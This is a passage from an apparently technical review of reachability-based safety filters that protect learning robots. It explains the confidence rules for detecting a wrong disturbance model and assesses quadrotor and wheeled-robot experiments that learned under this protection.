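Suppose the bound $D(x)$ contains the real disturbance at every state on a single level set, $V(x) = \alpha$, with $\alpha \ge 0$. If the robot starts with $V \ge \alpha$ and applies the safe policy whenever it reaches that level set, it always stays in the region where $V \ge \alpha$, even if the bound is wrong everywhere else.

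The proof follows the earlier argument that the safe policy can keep the robot inside any superlevel set. The robot can leave the region only by crossing the level set, where the safe policy keeps $V$ from falling under any disturbance within the bound. The bound therefore has to be correct only on the level set. If it is wrong inside the region, $V$ may fall faster than predicted, but only until the robot reaches the level set.

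Earlier reachability methods assumed that the bound was correct throughout $K$, or at least along the edge of the safe set, where $V = 0$. For the quadrotor with a bound of ±1.5 m/s², the level set at 0.3 m is a closed loop in the plane of altitude and velocity that stays at least 0.3 m from the floor and ceiling. An ordinary filter applies full thrust to a vehicle falling at 2 m/s when it is 0.57 m up. If the air in the lowest 0.25 m of the room pushes down at 3 m/s², twice the bound, the vehicle hits the floor at about 0.9 m/s. A filter that applies full thrust at $V = 0.3$ m stops the same vehicle 0.3 m above the floor, before it reaches that air.

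The filter doesn't need to identify the correct level sets in advance if it starts the safe policy early and leaves it on. If the bound is wrong at the robot's present state, $V$ may keep falling, but only until it reaches the first correct level set. A robot at $x$ is therefore protected if at least one level set between 0 and $V(x)$ is correct. The Berkeley group proposed three rules for deciding when to start the safe policy.

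### Shrinking the permitted region

The 2014 rule of Akametalu and colleagues judges each measured disturbance $\hat d$ by its distance from the edge of the bound. For an interval from $d_-$ to $d_+$, their reliability margin is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\min\{\hat d - d_-,\; d_+ - \hat d\}}{(d_+ - d_-)/2}.$$

The margin is 1 at the centre of the interval, 0 at either end and negative outside. The filter also stores a critical level $V_L$, which starts at zero. Whenever the margin is at or below a threshold $\rho_L$, the filter updates this level:

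$$V_L \leftarrow \max\{V(x),\, V_L\}.$$

The learning policy has control only where $V(x) > V_L$. Everywhere else, the safe policy takes over.

The disturbance bound in the previous section's example is −0.20 to 0.89 m/s², and the Berkeley group used a margin threshold of 0.1 in flight. If the vehicle measures a disturbance of −0.15 m/s² at a state where $V$ is 0.6 m, the measurement is 0.05 m/s² from the lower end of the interval. Dividing by the interval's half-width of 0.545 m/s² gives a margin of 0.09, which is below the threshold, so the critical level $V_L$ rises to 0.6 m and the safe policy takes over. The filter then treats the floor and the ceiling as if each had moved 0.6 m into the room, which leaves 1.6 m of the original 2.8 m. This restriction lasts until the next model arrives and resets $V_L$ to zero. Akametalu's 2017 slides describe the same step as growing the unsafe set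 to include the robot's current state.

In this example, the measurement was still inside the bound. A positive threshold makes the filter react before the bound fails, when a correct level set is more likely to remain below the robot. Raising the threshold makes this more likely, but it also makes the filter respond to smaller errors in the model.

The rule contracts the region even if the measurement is already outside the bound. If measurements keep contradicting the model as the safe policy raises $V$, each one raises $V_L$ further, until the vehicle hovers near the middle of the room, where $V$ is highest. Akametalu and colleagues describe this as the system's best effort given the available information. They consider a temporary restriction generally preferable to a crash.

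The rule restricts the robot in places where there is no evidence of a problem. For example, after a suspicious measurement near the floor, it also bars the robot from states near the ceiling with the same or lower $V$, even if the model is accurate there.

It also treats every measurement on its own, which makes it sensitive to noise. In the running example, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², so about one measurement in ten would have a margin below 0.1 even if the true disturbance were exactly in the middle of the bound. At 30 measurements a second, that would be about three false alarms a second, and $V_L$ can't decrease between models. A Gaussian process can weigh a new measurement against its noise and against earlier data. Akametalu's dissertation presents this as a way to unify constructing the bound and checking it, since the same statistical model does both.

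### The probability that some level set is correct

Once the safety analysis has used a bound $D(x)$, that bound stays fixed until the next recomputation. New measurements can still update the Gaussian process's estimate of $d(x)$. The update reuses the matrix inverse already computed for the old measurements, so adding 30 measurements to 300, for example, requires inverting only a 30 × 30 matrix instead of a 330 × 330 one. The revised estimate gives a new probability that the disturbance lies inside the old bound.

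The global rule of Fisac and colleagues applies this to the level-set result. They define the global safety confidence as

$$\gamma(x) = P\big(\text{for some } \alpha \in [0, V(x)],\; d(y) \in D(y) \text{ at every } y \text{ with } V(y) = \alpha\big),$$

given all measurements so far. The learning policy keeps control while $V(x) > 0$ and $\gamma(x)$ is above a threshold $\gamma_0$. Otherwise the safe policy takes over. If it takes over when the confidence is exactly $\gamma_0$, there is a probability of $\gamma_0$ that a correct level set exists and the robot stays safe for ever. The robot may survive even if no level set is correct, because the real disturbance need not keep pushing in a harmful direction. The threshold is therefore a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

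Suppose the filter considers only three level sets, which are correct with probability 0.60 at $V = 0$, 0.75 at $V = 0.2$ m and 0.90 at $V = 0.5$ m, because the robot has less data from near the floor. Suppose also that whenever one of them is correct, so are those at higher values of $V$. At $V = 0.6$ m, the robot could rely on any of the three, so its global confidence is 0.90. Just below 0.5 m, only the lower two remain, and confidence drops to 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the safe policy takes over there, which in effect moves the boundary from $V = 0$ to $V = 0.5$ m, a level set that the evidence supports.

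An exact calculation of $\gamma(x)$ is impossible because each level set contains infinitely many states. Fisac and colleagues therefore test $I$ sample points on each of $S$ level sets:

$$\gamma(x) \approx P\Big(\text{for some } s \le S,\; d(x_{s,i}) \in D(x_{s,i}) \text{ for all } i \le I\Big).$$

This has to be a joint probability, because disturbances at neighbouring states are correlated. If each of 25 points satisfies the bound with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them do is 0.95 if they always satisfy or violate it together, but only 0.28 if they are independent. Computing the joint probability for the actual correlations requires integrating a normal distribution with one dimension per sample point. Fisac and colleagues put the practical limit at about 25 dimensions, which would allow only five points on each of five level sets.

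They get more out of those 25 dimensions by calculating a lower bound:

$$\underline{\gamma}(x) = \max_{\alpha \in [0,V(x)]} P\big(d(y) \in D(y) \text{ at every } y \text{ with } V(y) = \alpha\big).$$

The probability that at least one level set is correct is no smaller than the probability that the most reliable one is correct. Using this lower bound, the computer can treat each level set separately and give each its own 25 points. The bound makes the filter somewhat more cautious than necessary. If two level sets were each correct with probability 0.7, independently, the probability that at least one is correct would be 0.91, but the lower bound would be 0.7.

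Sampling can cause the opposite error, making the calculated figure too high, because a disturbance can satisfy the bound at all 25 points and violate it between them. Fisac and colleagues assume that $d(x)$ doesn't change abruptly, which makes the error small if the points are close together. But 25 points may not be close enough on a loop that spans most of the room and several metres per second of velocity.

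The limit of 25 no longer holds. Azzimonti and Ginsbourger (2016), in *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors*, describe later versions of the same integration method as the state of the art for up to 100 dimensions, and developed their own method for more than 1,000. Their method calculates the joint probability accurately for a small group of points and estimates the contribution of the rest by random sampling. In their test with 1,000 points, choosing a group that favoured the points most likely to cross the threshold clearly outperformed choosing one at random. On a level set of $V$, the equivalent would be to favour the states where the bound looks weakest.

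*mnorm* (2026), which describes a package for the statistics language R, reports tests in which one joint probability took about 0.01 seconds to compute in 16 dimensions, 0.05 to 0.07 seconds in 64 and 0.16 to 0.20 seconds in 128, with errors below 0.25%. In 512 dimensions it took about 2.5 seconds. These were standard test problems with equal correlations between all variables, so a level set could take more or less time. At these speeds, ten level sets with 128 points each would take roughly 2 seconds, as long as the quadrotor took to recompute its whole safe set. With 16 points each, they would take a tenth of a second, or three control periods. The probabilities don't depend on where the robot is, so the computer could calculate them once for each group of new measurements and look up the best one below the current $V$.

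Another approach is to choose a bound that is likely to hold everywhere at once. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) defines a probabilistic uniform error bound as a function $\eta(x)$ that satisfies

$$|\bar d(x) - d(x)| \le \eta(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ in a given set},$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, written here for the disturbance estimate $\bar d(x)$. If the safety analysis used $\bar d(x) \pm \eta(x)$ as its bound, every level set in the given region would be correct with that probability, and no sampling would be necessary. Such a bound has to be at least as wide as one that holds with the same probability at each state separately, so the safe set would be no larger and could be much smaller. It would also rest on the data available when the computer calculated it, so later measurements could still contradict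 it.

### Checking only the present state

Even the lower bound may take too long for a robot that relies on its on-board computer. Fisac and colleagues therefore offer a local rule, which they used in their flights. The local safety confidence $\lambda(x)$ is the current probability that the disturbance at the robot's present state lies within the bound. For a single disturbance component,

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d_+ - m}{s\sqrt{2}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d_- - m}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)\right],$$

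where $d_-$ and $d_+$ are the ends of the old bound at $x$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance according to all the data so far. The formula gives the share of the new normal distribution that falls inside the old interval. With several components, the filter multiplies their probabilities. The learning policy keeps control while $V(x) > 0$ and $\lambda(x)$ is above a threshold $\lambda_0$.

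In the running example, the disturbance bound is −0.20 to 0.89 m/s², and the estimate was originally in the middle, at 0.35. New data move the estimate to −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The upper end of the bound is now 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of exceeding it is negligible. The lower end is only 0.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of a disturbance beyond it is about 0.30. Local confidence therefore falls from 0.95 to about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.8, the safe policy takes over, even though the best estimate is still inside the bound.

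A single new measurement of −0.51 m/s² at the same state would shift the estimate that far. It would also reduce the standard deviation to 0.20, making the confidence 0.77. Fisac and colleagues kept the old standard deviation in their flights to simplify the programming. They call this conservative, which is true while the estimate stays inside the bound. Once the estimate is outside, a larger standard deviation raises the confidence, though never above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 or more would still trigger the safe policy.

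The table compares the 2014 margin with the local confidence after one new measurement, with the old standard deviation kept as in the flights.

| New measurement (m/s²) | Reliability margin (2014) | Local confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.70 |

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8, the measurement of −0.15 triggers the 2014 rule but not the local one, because the Gaussian process models part of the discrepancy as noise. Several such measurements in a row would lower the estimate enough to trigger the local rule as well.

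If the safe policy acts, the probability that it keeps $V$ from falling at that moment is at least $\lambda(x)$. The probability can be higher because some disturbances outside the bound are harmless or even helpful, such as an unexpectedly strong upward push on a falling vehicle. The local rule does not distinguish these from harmful disturbances. If the estimate had moved up to 0.74 m/s² instead of down to −0.05, the confidence would also have been 0.70, and the safe policy would still have taken over.

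This guarantee covers only a short time. A disturbance strictly inside the bound stays inside for at least

$$\Delta t = \frac{\text{distance to the edge of the bound}}{(L_d + L_D)\,C_f},$$

where $L_d$ and $L_D$ limit how fast the disturbance and the bound can change from one state to the next, and $C_f$ limits how fast the state itself can change. Suppose that both depend only on altitude and change by at most 0.5 m/s² per metre. For a vehicle moving at up to 3 m/s, a disturbance 0.15 m/s² inside the edge is certain to remain inside for only 0.05 seconds, or one and a half control periods.

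### Returning control and choosing thresholds

After a contraction under the 2014 rule, the learning policy regains control as soon as $V$ rises above $V_L$, but it has a smaller region to operate in until the next model arrives. The two Bayesian rules impose no such lasting restriction and return control whenever confidence is back above its threshold and $V$ is positive.

Under the local rule, confidence in the model can recover when the robot moves to a place where the model fits better. If the contradiction occurred at 0.5 m and the length scale is 0.5 m, the disturbances at 0.5 m and 1.5 m have a correlation of only 0.14. The contradictory measurements therefore barely affect the estimate at 1.5 m, and a vehicle there can resume learning. If the learning policy dives again, the stored measurements lower the confidence on the way down. The filter thus blocks only the region around the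 contradiction. Under the global rule, moving to a state with a higher $V$ also helps because it leaves more level sets below the robot. Under either rule, further measurements may show that the bound was right after all.

The threshold $\lambda_0$ must be lower than $p$, the probability used to construct the bound. Local confidence equals $p$ at every state immediately after a recomputation, so otherwise the learning policy would never have control. The gap between $\lambda_0$ and $p$ determines how much new measurements can contradict the model before the safe policy takes over. The table shows how far the estimate has to move for this to happen if the standard deviation stays at 0.28 m/s².

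| $p$ | $\lambda_0 = 0.9$ | $\lambda_0 = 0.8$ | $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.18 m/s² | 0.31 m/s² | 0.55 m/s² |
| 0.99 | 0.36 m/s² | 0.49 m/s² | 0.72 m/s² |
| 0.999 | 0.56 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² | 0.92 m/s² |

In the worked example, the estimate moved by 0.40 m/s², which triggers the safe policy at $p = 0.95$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.8$ but wouldn't at $p = 0.99$. A designer who wants fewer interruptions can raise $p$, which shrinks the safe set, or lower $\lambda_0$, which increases the chance that the disturbance leaves the bound before the filter reacts.

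The global threshold is harder to set. Confidence in a level set can't exceed confidence at its least certain point, so right after a recomputation the lower bound on global confidence is at most $p$. With 25 independent points and $p = 0.95$, the bound would be 0.28, and a threshold of 0.8 would keep the learner from acting before anything had gone wrong. Raising $p$ to 0.999 would raise the bound to 0.975 but would again shrink the safe set.

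### A safe policy from a doubted model

The local rule is awkward because, when it detects that the model is unreliable, it switches the robot to a safe policy computed from that same model.

For the falling quadrotor, the danger is that the filter commands full thrust too late. Full thrust is still the best way to stop a fall, whatever the disturbance. If the vehicle is falling at 3 m/s and the model allows for at most 0.20 m/s² of downward push, the predicted stopping distance is 0.94 m. With a real push of 1.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 1.29 m. If the local confidence drops below its threshold when $V$ is 0.5 m, the vehicle stops 0.15 m above the floor. If this happens when $V$ is 0.2 m, the vehicle hits the floor at about 1 m/s. The local rule uses the same threshold in both cases because it does not account for how much room is left. On a robot that steers, the safe policy could also choose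 the wrong direction, such as away from one wall and towards a stronger draught near another.

Fisac and colleagues accept that the local rule doesn't ensure safety globally, but defend it as a useful heuristic that keeps the robot out of unexplored and possibly dangerous regions. They add that if one of the level sets below the robot is correct, the safe policy will hold the robot there even if the filter hasn't checked that level set, so the local guarantee becomes a global one. This defence is reasonable when the model is wrong only in one area, as in their flight with a fan near the floor, but much weaker when the model is wrong everywhere, because there may then be no correct level set to stop the robot.

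A later method makes the safe policy itself avoid states where the model is unreliable. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) considers robots that use cameras to observe their surroundings. A neural network called a world model compresses the images into a state $z$ and predicts how an action will change $z$. In unfamiliar situations, the predictions can be badly wrong. In one example, the training data included no runs in which a simulated car entered a forbidden region. When the car drives into this region, the world model predicts that it will suddenly jump to a safe state outside. A safety analysis based on that prediction would approve the manoeuvre.

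To prevent this, they train several networks to predict the next state and use their disagreement, $u$, as a measure of doubt. They then replace the margin function $l(z)$ with

$$\min\{\, l(z),\; c\,(\varepsilon - u) \,\},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable disagreement. A state with too much disagreement now counts as a failure, just like a collision. The reachability calculation is otherwise the same, and its safe policy steers away from both. They tested the method in simulation and on a robot arm, including a game of Jenga in which a person controlled the arm remotely and the filter corrected dangerous moves.

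Setting $\varepsilon$ from held-out data makes the filter accept familiar situations with a chosen probability, but gives no corresponding guarantee that it will recognise unfamiliar ones, because the data contain no examples of them. The networks' disagreement also depends on their training data, so it may stay low if someone switches on a fan in a familiar room. The Berkeley check can detect such a change because it compares the model with the robot's current motion.

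## What happened when physical vehicles learned under this protection?

Few robots have learned on hardware with a reachability filter between the learning algorithm and the motors. Most were quadrotors from Tomlin's group that flew indoors for a minute or two at a time. In the earliest experiment, failure meant losing sight of another vehicle.

### Keeping a ground vehicle in view

*Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis* (Gillula, 2013) describes a quadrotor that had to keep a ground vehicle below it in view at all times while learning a model of how the vehicle moved. The designers initially knew only the limits of that motion. This fits the reachability game if the constraint set contains every state in which the ground vehicle is visible, and the ground vehicle is the opponent, free to move in any way within its limits.

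Safety and learning conflict over how high the quadrotor should fly. A camera that points straight down and sees 30 degrees to each side covers a circle with a radius of 0.58 m from 1 m up and 1.15 m from 2 m up. If the quadrotor doesn't follow, a target that drives away from the centre at 1 m/s leaves the smaller circle in 0.58 seconds and the larger one in 1.15 seconds. But from 2 m each pixel covers twice the width of floor, so the camera locates the target half as precisely.

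*A Literature Review of Learning and Optimization Methods Applied to Quadrotor Control* (Xiao, 2016), a student survey, reports that hovering higher in the experiment was safer but gave the learner less information. According to Xiao, the team also tested one version that only learned and another that only protected the view of the target. The full method kept the safety-only version's guarantee and still learned how the target moved. This account is second-hand and qualitative, so it gives little evidence of how reliable the method was.

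### Learning to hold an altitude

In the tracking task, the quadrotor learned about another vehicle. Gillula and Tomlin then had it learn to control its own altitude while the safe set changed with the data. The learned controller beat their hand-tuned one, so the filter evidently didn't prevent useful learning. The hand-tuned baseline was the team's own earlier controller, so the comparison doesn't show how the learned controller would rank among good quadrotor controllers.

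In later flights, Fisac and colleagues followed Gillula and Tomlin in giving the learner separate features for positive and negative values of velocity and position error, because the rotors may respond differently in a climb and a descent. The algorithm then learns the gains of a hybrid proportional-integral-derivative controller, which sets the thrust from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

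### A safe set that was too large

Akametalu and colleagues moved to a Pelican, a research quadrotor made by Ascending Technologies. A Vicon motion capture system, which tracks a vehicle with cameras around the room, measured its state. As in all the later Berkeley flights, only vertical motion was at stake. The model had three state variables:

$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = k_T x_3^2 + g + d(x), \qquad \dot x_3 = k_p(u - x_3),$$

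where $x_3$ is the average rotor speed and $u$ is the commanded speed. With the measured time constant of 0.15 seconds, rotors that start from rest reach 63% of the commanded speed after 0.15 seconds. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so at that moment they produce only 40% of the commanded lift. A vehicle falling at 3 m/s would already have dropped at least 0.45 m.

These flights focused on how the filter performs when its disturbance model is wrong, rather than on reinforcement learning. The vehicle followed a planned 60-second altitude path instead of a learning policy. The path deliberately led it out of the permitted range of 0.5 to 2.8 m and sent it quickly towards the floor and ceiling. Such a path tests the filter about as hard as a bad policy would, and it is the same in every run.

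On the first run, the disturbance bound was a cautious guess. The filter added thrust near the floor and cut it near the ceiling, and every measurement fell within the bound. After the run, a Gaussian process fitted to the data gave a new bound of two standard deviations either side of the estimate, and the reachability calculation then produced a larger safe set.

That set was too large. Five seconds into the next run, a measurement came close enough to the edge of the bound to push the reliability margin below its threshold of 0.1, so the filter contracted the permitted region. It did this several times during the run, and the vehicle stayed inside the contracted region. The data from the run led to a smaller third set.

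The check intervened as intended, but nobody flew the vehicle with the oversized set and the check turned off, so the run doesn't show that the vehicle would have crashed without the check.

### A bound ten times too small

The same team made such a comparison, starting with a disturbance bound ten times smaller than the original. They flew the Pelican for 60 seconds with a standard filter and for another 60 seconds with the check on incoming measurements, using the same initial safe set both times. The lower limit was now 0.2 m, the height of the vehicle's reference point when it rests on the ground, and the path no longer led outside the permitted range.

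The vehicle with the standard filter left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice in a row. With the check active, the first measurements contradicted the bound. The filter repeatedly shrank the permitted region until the vehicle reached the grid cell with the highest $V$, where it stayed until the computer had a new model. The new safe set was about as large as the first one in the earlier experiment, so the vehicle could resume flying.

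The narrow bound was dangerous because it could make the filter overestimate how hard the vehicle could brake. If the full-sized bound is ±1.5 m/s², a tenth of it is ±0.15 m/s². With the running example's thrust, the filter would then use a braking deceleration of 4.85 m/s² and would not interrupt a fall at 3 m/s until the vehicle was 0.93 m above the floor. If the real disturbance were a downward push of 1.5 m/s², the vehicle would hit the floor at about 1.6 m/s.

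This was an easy error to detect. If the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s², about 62% of measurements would fall outside a bound of ±0.15 m/s² even with no disturbance, and the check would contract the region whether or not the vehicle was in danger. The test shows that the safe policy can rescue a vehicle whose model is wrong everywhere, but it doesn't show that the check can distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. Akametalu and colleagues call the test an extreme case.

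### From zero weights to tracking in a minute

In the next flights, Fisac and colleagues had a policy learn to fly the vehicle. They used the Pelican and a lighter quadrotor, the Hummingbird, again with motion capture. The learning algorithm and the safety controller ran in MATLAB on a laptop that communicated with the vehicle by radio. They went back to a model with two state variables, altitude and vertical velocity.

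The learning algorithm was policy gradient via the signed derivative, which Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had published in 2009. An ordinary policy gradient method has to estimate how much each thrust command changed every later altitude. This method keeps only the sign of that effect, which a designer can give without a model: more thrust leads to a higher altitude. If we leave out the velocity error, the update for the weight $\theta_i$ of feature $\phi_i$ is

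$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \frac{\alpha}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Big[\,r\,u_t + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{H} q\,\big(x_1(t') - x_1^*(t')\big)\Big]\phi_i(x_t).$$

Here $x_1^*$ is the target altitude, $H$ is the number of time steps considered, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The constants $q$ and $r$ weight altitude errors and thrust in the cost.

Suppose the vehicle hovers at 0.3 m when its target is 1.5 m, and one feature is the distance below the target. Every altitude error is then −1.2 m, so the bracket is negative as long as the thrust term is small, and the feature's weight rises. The next time the vehicle is below its target, the policy will command more thrust. This works even when every weight starts at zero, because the features aren't zero.

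The Pelican began in mid-air with all weights at zero. Its reference path switched abruptly between hovering at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m. The disturbance bound stayed at ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, and the confidence check was off. The vehicle fell to the boundary of the safe set, where the filter commanded full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the floor.

Each time the safe policy lifted the vehicle back inside the boundary, the learning policy made several failed attempts to fly. These overrides slowed learning because the algorithm was on-policy.

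At about 40 seconds, the policy managed to climb towards its target. From then on it stayed in control for longer and learned faster, and by 60 seconds it roughly tracked the path. It kept improving until the published record ends, at about 140 seconds.

Even after 60 seconds, the filter still took over during the fast descents. With the running example's thrust and this bound, the highest safe falling speed is 2.6 m/s at an altitude of 1 m, 1.9 m/s at 0.5 m and 0.8 m/s at 0.1 m. A reward that depends only on tracking doesn't train the policy to slow down in time. The performance at the end of the flight therefore came from both the policy and the filter.

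This flight needs no comparison flight without the filter, because a quadrotor with its motors off in mid-air will hit the floor. It is the best hardware evidence that the filter works with an arbitrarily bad policy. However, it is only one flight, which Akametalu presented again in the 2017 slides and included in the 2018 dissertation.

### Recomputing the safe set in mid-air

Fisac and colleagues describe their framework as four components: the learning policy, the safe policy, the recomputation of the safe set, and the check on the bound. Only one of their three experiments ran all four together. In that experiment, the Pelican followed the same path between 1.5 m and 0.1 m, again starting with a bound of ±1.5 m/s². This time the weights began at hand-tuned values, so the vehicle could fly from the start.

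The computer collected data for 10 seconds, then spent about 2 seconds fitting a Gaussian process and solving the game. The vehicle began using the new tables about 12 seconds into the flight, without landing. In the 2014 experiment with the oversized set, the tables were updated only between runs.

As in 2014, the first learned set was too permissive. Soon after the switch, the measured disturbances repeatedly approached the edge of the new bound. Several times, the local safety confidence dropped below its threshold and the safe policy lifted the vehicle away from the floor. During this period, the vehicle did not follow its path down to the low target. Another recomputation from the first 20 seconds of data gave a smaller set. The vehicle then resumed tracking, and low confidence triggered no further overrides.

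The filter used the faulty set for roughly ten seconds. Each descent it interrupted helped correct the set by adding measurements from states where the model was poor to the next batch. A filter that only kept the vehicle high up would have protected it without improving the model.

Fisac and colleagues also compare the whole trajectory with the final safe set, the one the recomputations settled on. The vehicle left its cautious initial set during the flight but never left the final one, even before the computer had calculated it. That is encouraging, but the final set isn't an independent measure of safety, because the data behind it came from the same flight. A Gaussian process is most certain about states the vehicle has already visited.

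### A fan near the floor

In both flights where the learned safe sets were too large, the error came from the data, and the room did not change. For the remaining test, Fisac and colleagues changed the room during the flight. They used the Hummingbird, which is more agile than the Pelican but more sensitive to wind, and gave it a bound of ±2 m/s², ample for ordinary flight. The safe set stayed fixed while the vehicle followed a slow, wave-shaped altitude path and the learning algorithm improved on hand-tuned weights.

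About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan. It stood on the floor and blew sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect was stronger at lower altitudes. The stabilising controllers had to work harder to keep the vehicle level and in place, which also disturbed its vertical motion.

Tilting is one way this can happen. In the running example, full thrust produces an acceleration of 14.8 m/s² before subtracting gravity. If the vehicle leans 15 degrees into the wind, it loses 0.5 m/s² of vertical acceleration. At 30 degrees it loses 2 m/s², which is the whole width of the bound on that side. The stabilising controllers also speed up some motors relative to others, but motors already at full power can't go any faster.

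The team flew the test with and without the check on the bound. Without it, the vehicle entered the disturbed air and hit the ground several times, and did so again the next time the path led it down. With the check, the local confidence fell as the vehicle neared the floor, and the safe policy took over. The vehicle then stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight and never touched the ground.

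This tests the check better than the undersized bound did, because the model had been adequate for 45 seconds and the check had to distinguish a real change from ordinary noise. It also left the vehicle free to fly at higher altitudes. Fisac and colleagues consider the result strong evidence that the local check is useful beyond what its proof covers.

However, the fan's position made the problem easier. The airflow grew stronger towards the floor, so a descending vehicle met weaker airflow first, while it still had room to stop. If the researchers had switched the fan on when the vehicle was already close to the floor and descending fast, the safe policy would have had much less room to stop it.

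Because the safe set was fixed, the experiment also did not show what the vehicle could have learned about the new conditions. If the set had been recomputed, the data from the edge of the airflow might have produced a bound that allowed the vehicle to fly lower again, but more slowly. The data might equally have produced a set that was too large, like the first set learned in the Pelican's flight.

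### A wheeled robot and a different kind of learner

Years later, in *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a separate team (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled research robot. Their filter starts from an approximate model, accounts for the size of the model's local errors, and becomes more conservative where those errors matter for safety.

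The method works with any off-policy learning algorithm. These algorithms can learn from the filter's actions, but the quadrotor's on-policy algorithm gained little from them.

Lu and colleagues report that the robot could learn safely in the real world with minimal human intervention, which is a weaker claim than learning with no help. The quadrotor flights didn't measure human intervention, which matters because a robot that needs a person's help can't learn unattended for long. A ground robot is also easier to keep safe than a quadrotor, because it can usually reach safety by stopping, whereas a quadrotor needs continuous thrust to stay up.

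Another way to bring reachability to physical robots is to finish the learning before the robots run. *Learning Robust Policies via Interpretable Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Disturbances* (2024) describes a pursuit game between two small TurtleBot3 robots in a square arena 2 m across, where one robot heads for a target area and the other tries to catch it. The defender's policy trained for 10 million steps, which would take a real robot more than 11 days of continuous driving at ten steps a second. The Pelican learned rough tracking in one minute, but it was adjusting the weights of a simple controller for a single thrust command.

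### How much weight the experiments can bear

The table lists the experiments in which a vehicle learned a policy or a model on hardware. "Check" means the filter compared new measurements with its disturbance bound during the run.

| Experiment | Vehicle | What it learned | Starting bound | Safe set recomputed? | Check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillula, tracking | Quadrotor | Motion of a ground vehicle | Limits on the target's motion | No | No | Kept the guarantee and learned the motion |
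| Gillula and Tomlin, altitude | Quadrotor | Altitude controller and disturbance | Worst-case disturbance | Yes | No | Beat the hand-tuned controller |
| Akametalu and colleagues, 60-second path | Pelican | Disturbance | Cautious, same everywhere | Between runs | Yes | Oversized set contracted, no crash |
| Akametalu and colleagues, undersized bound | Pelican | Disturbance | Ten times smaller | Yes, with check | With and without | Two ground hits without, none with |
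| Fisac and colleagues, zero weights | Pelican | Altitude controller | ±1.5 m/s² | No | No | Rough tracking by 60 seconds, no crash |
| Fisac and colleagues, recomputed sets | Pelican | Altitude controller and disturbance | ±1.5 m/s² | In flight | Yes | Oversized set corrected, no crash |
| Fisac and colleagues, fan | Hummingbird | Altitude controller | ±2 m/s² | No | With and without | Repeated ground hits without, none with |
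| Lu and colleagues | Turtlebot 2 | Policy, with an off-policy algorithm | Approximate model | Filter adapts to local errors | Adapts to model mismatch | Safe learning with minimal human intervention |

The papers by Akametalu and colleagues and by Fisac and colleagues present six flights that had the intended protection, three in each paper, and none ended in a crash. If every flight had the same risk of crashing, six successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a crash rate as high as 39%. Both teams wrote that they meant to illustrate the method, which one good flight is enough to do, but six flights are too few to estimate its failure rate.

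The two comparisons with and without the check cover only four flights. In each pair, only the unchecked vehicle hit the ground. If two of the four flights were bound to crash regardless of the filter, this pattern would occur by chance one time in six. The details of the flights are stronger evidence than the number of crashes. In the fan test, the unchecked vehicle crashed both times it entered the disturbed air, while the checked vehicle turned back where the model began to fail.

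The filter has been proven to work with any learning algorithm, but the Berkeley flights with a learning policy, from 2012 onward, all used a simple altitude controller. A large neural network could change its commands more erratically from one control period to the next. The zero-weight flight suggests that this wouldn't affect safety, since no policy is much worse than turning the motors off, but chattering and slow learning could be more serious.

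No flight combined an untrained policy with a changing safe set. The zero-weight flight had a fixed bound, and the flight with recomputed sets started from a controller that already worked. Combining the two could be harder than doing either alone. In its first ten seconds, an untrained quadrotor falls once and then hovers mostly just above the floor, so its first batch of data would cover a narrow range of states. The two oversized sets show that fitting a Gaussian process to a poor first batch can make the safe set too large.

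Motion capture also made the experiments easier. The method assumes that the robot knows its full state, which is nearly true in a room full of tracking cameras. Outdoors, a drone has to estimate its velocity from less accurate sensors. If the running example's vehicle is falling at 3.5 m/s but its estimate is 3 m/s, it needs 1.75 m to stop, but the filter allows only 1.29 m. The quadrotors also depended on a laptop and a radio link, and the safety analysis does not model a lost connection.

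The models were also small. The examples in Akametalu's dissertation had only two to four state variables. In 2021, *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* still described work on learning and updating the safety analysis as limited to systems of about two dimensions. The vertical flights stayed within that limit because a separate controller handled everything else, and the fan test showed how what the model left out can disturb the vertical motion.

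Learning-based model predictive control, a related method that Tomlin helped develop, had more demanding hardware tests at about the same time. It plans a short trajectory at every step, using a learned model to predict performance and a fixed model with a bounded error to enforce the constraints. According to Xiao, a quadrotor with ten state variables overshot its target position by 62% less with this method than with the same kind of planner without learning. It also caught a hand-thrown ball in 90% of attempts and stayed stable when the researchers corrupted the learned model with noise.

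Those guarantees require a linear model, which reachability does not. Fisac and colleagues also object that a safety model fixed in advance restricts exploration at best and fails to protect the robot at worst. In the fan test, for example, a bound that had been adequate for 45 seconds became inadequate when the airflow changed. But the hardware evidence from those years favours the rival method for agile flight in three dimensions.

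## What is guaranteed, and under which assumptions?

Fisac and colleagues prove three guarantees for their filter, which differ greatly in strength.

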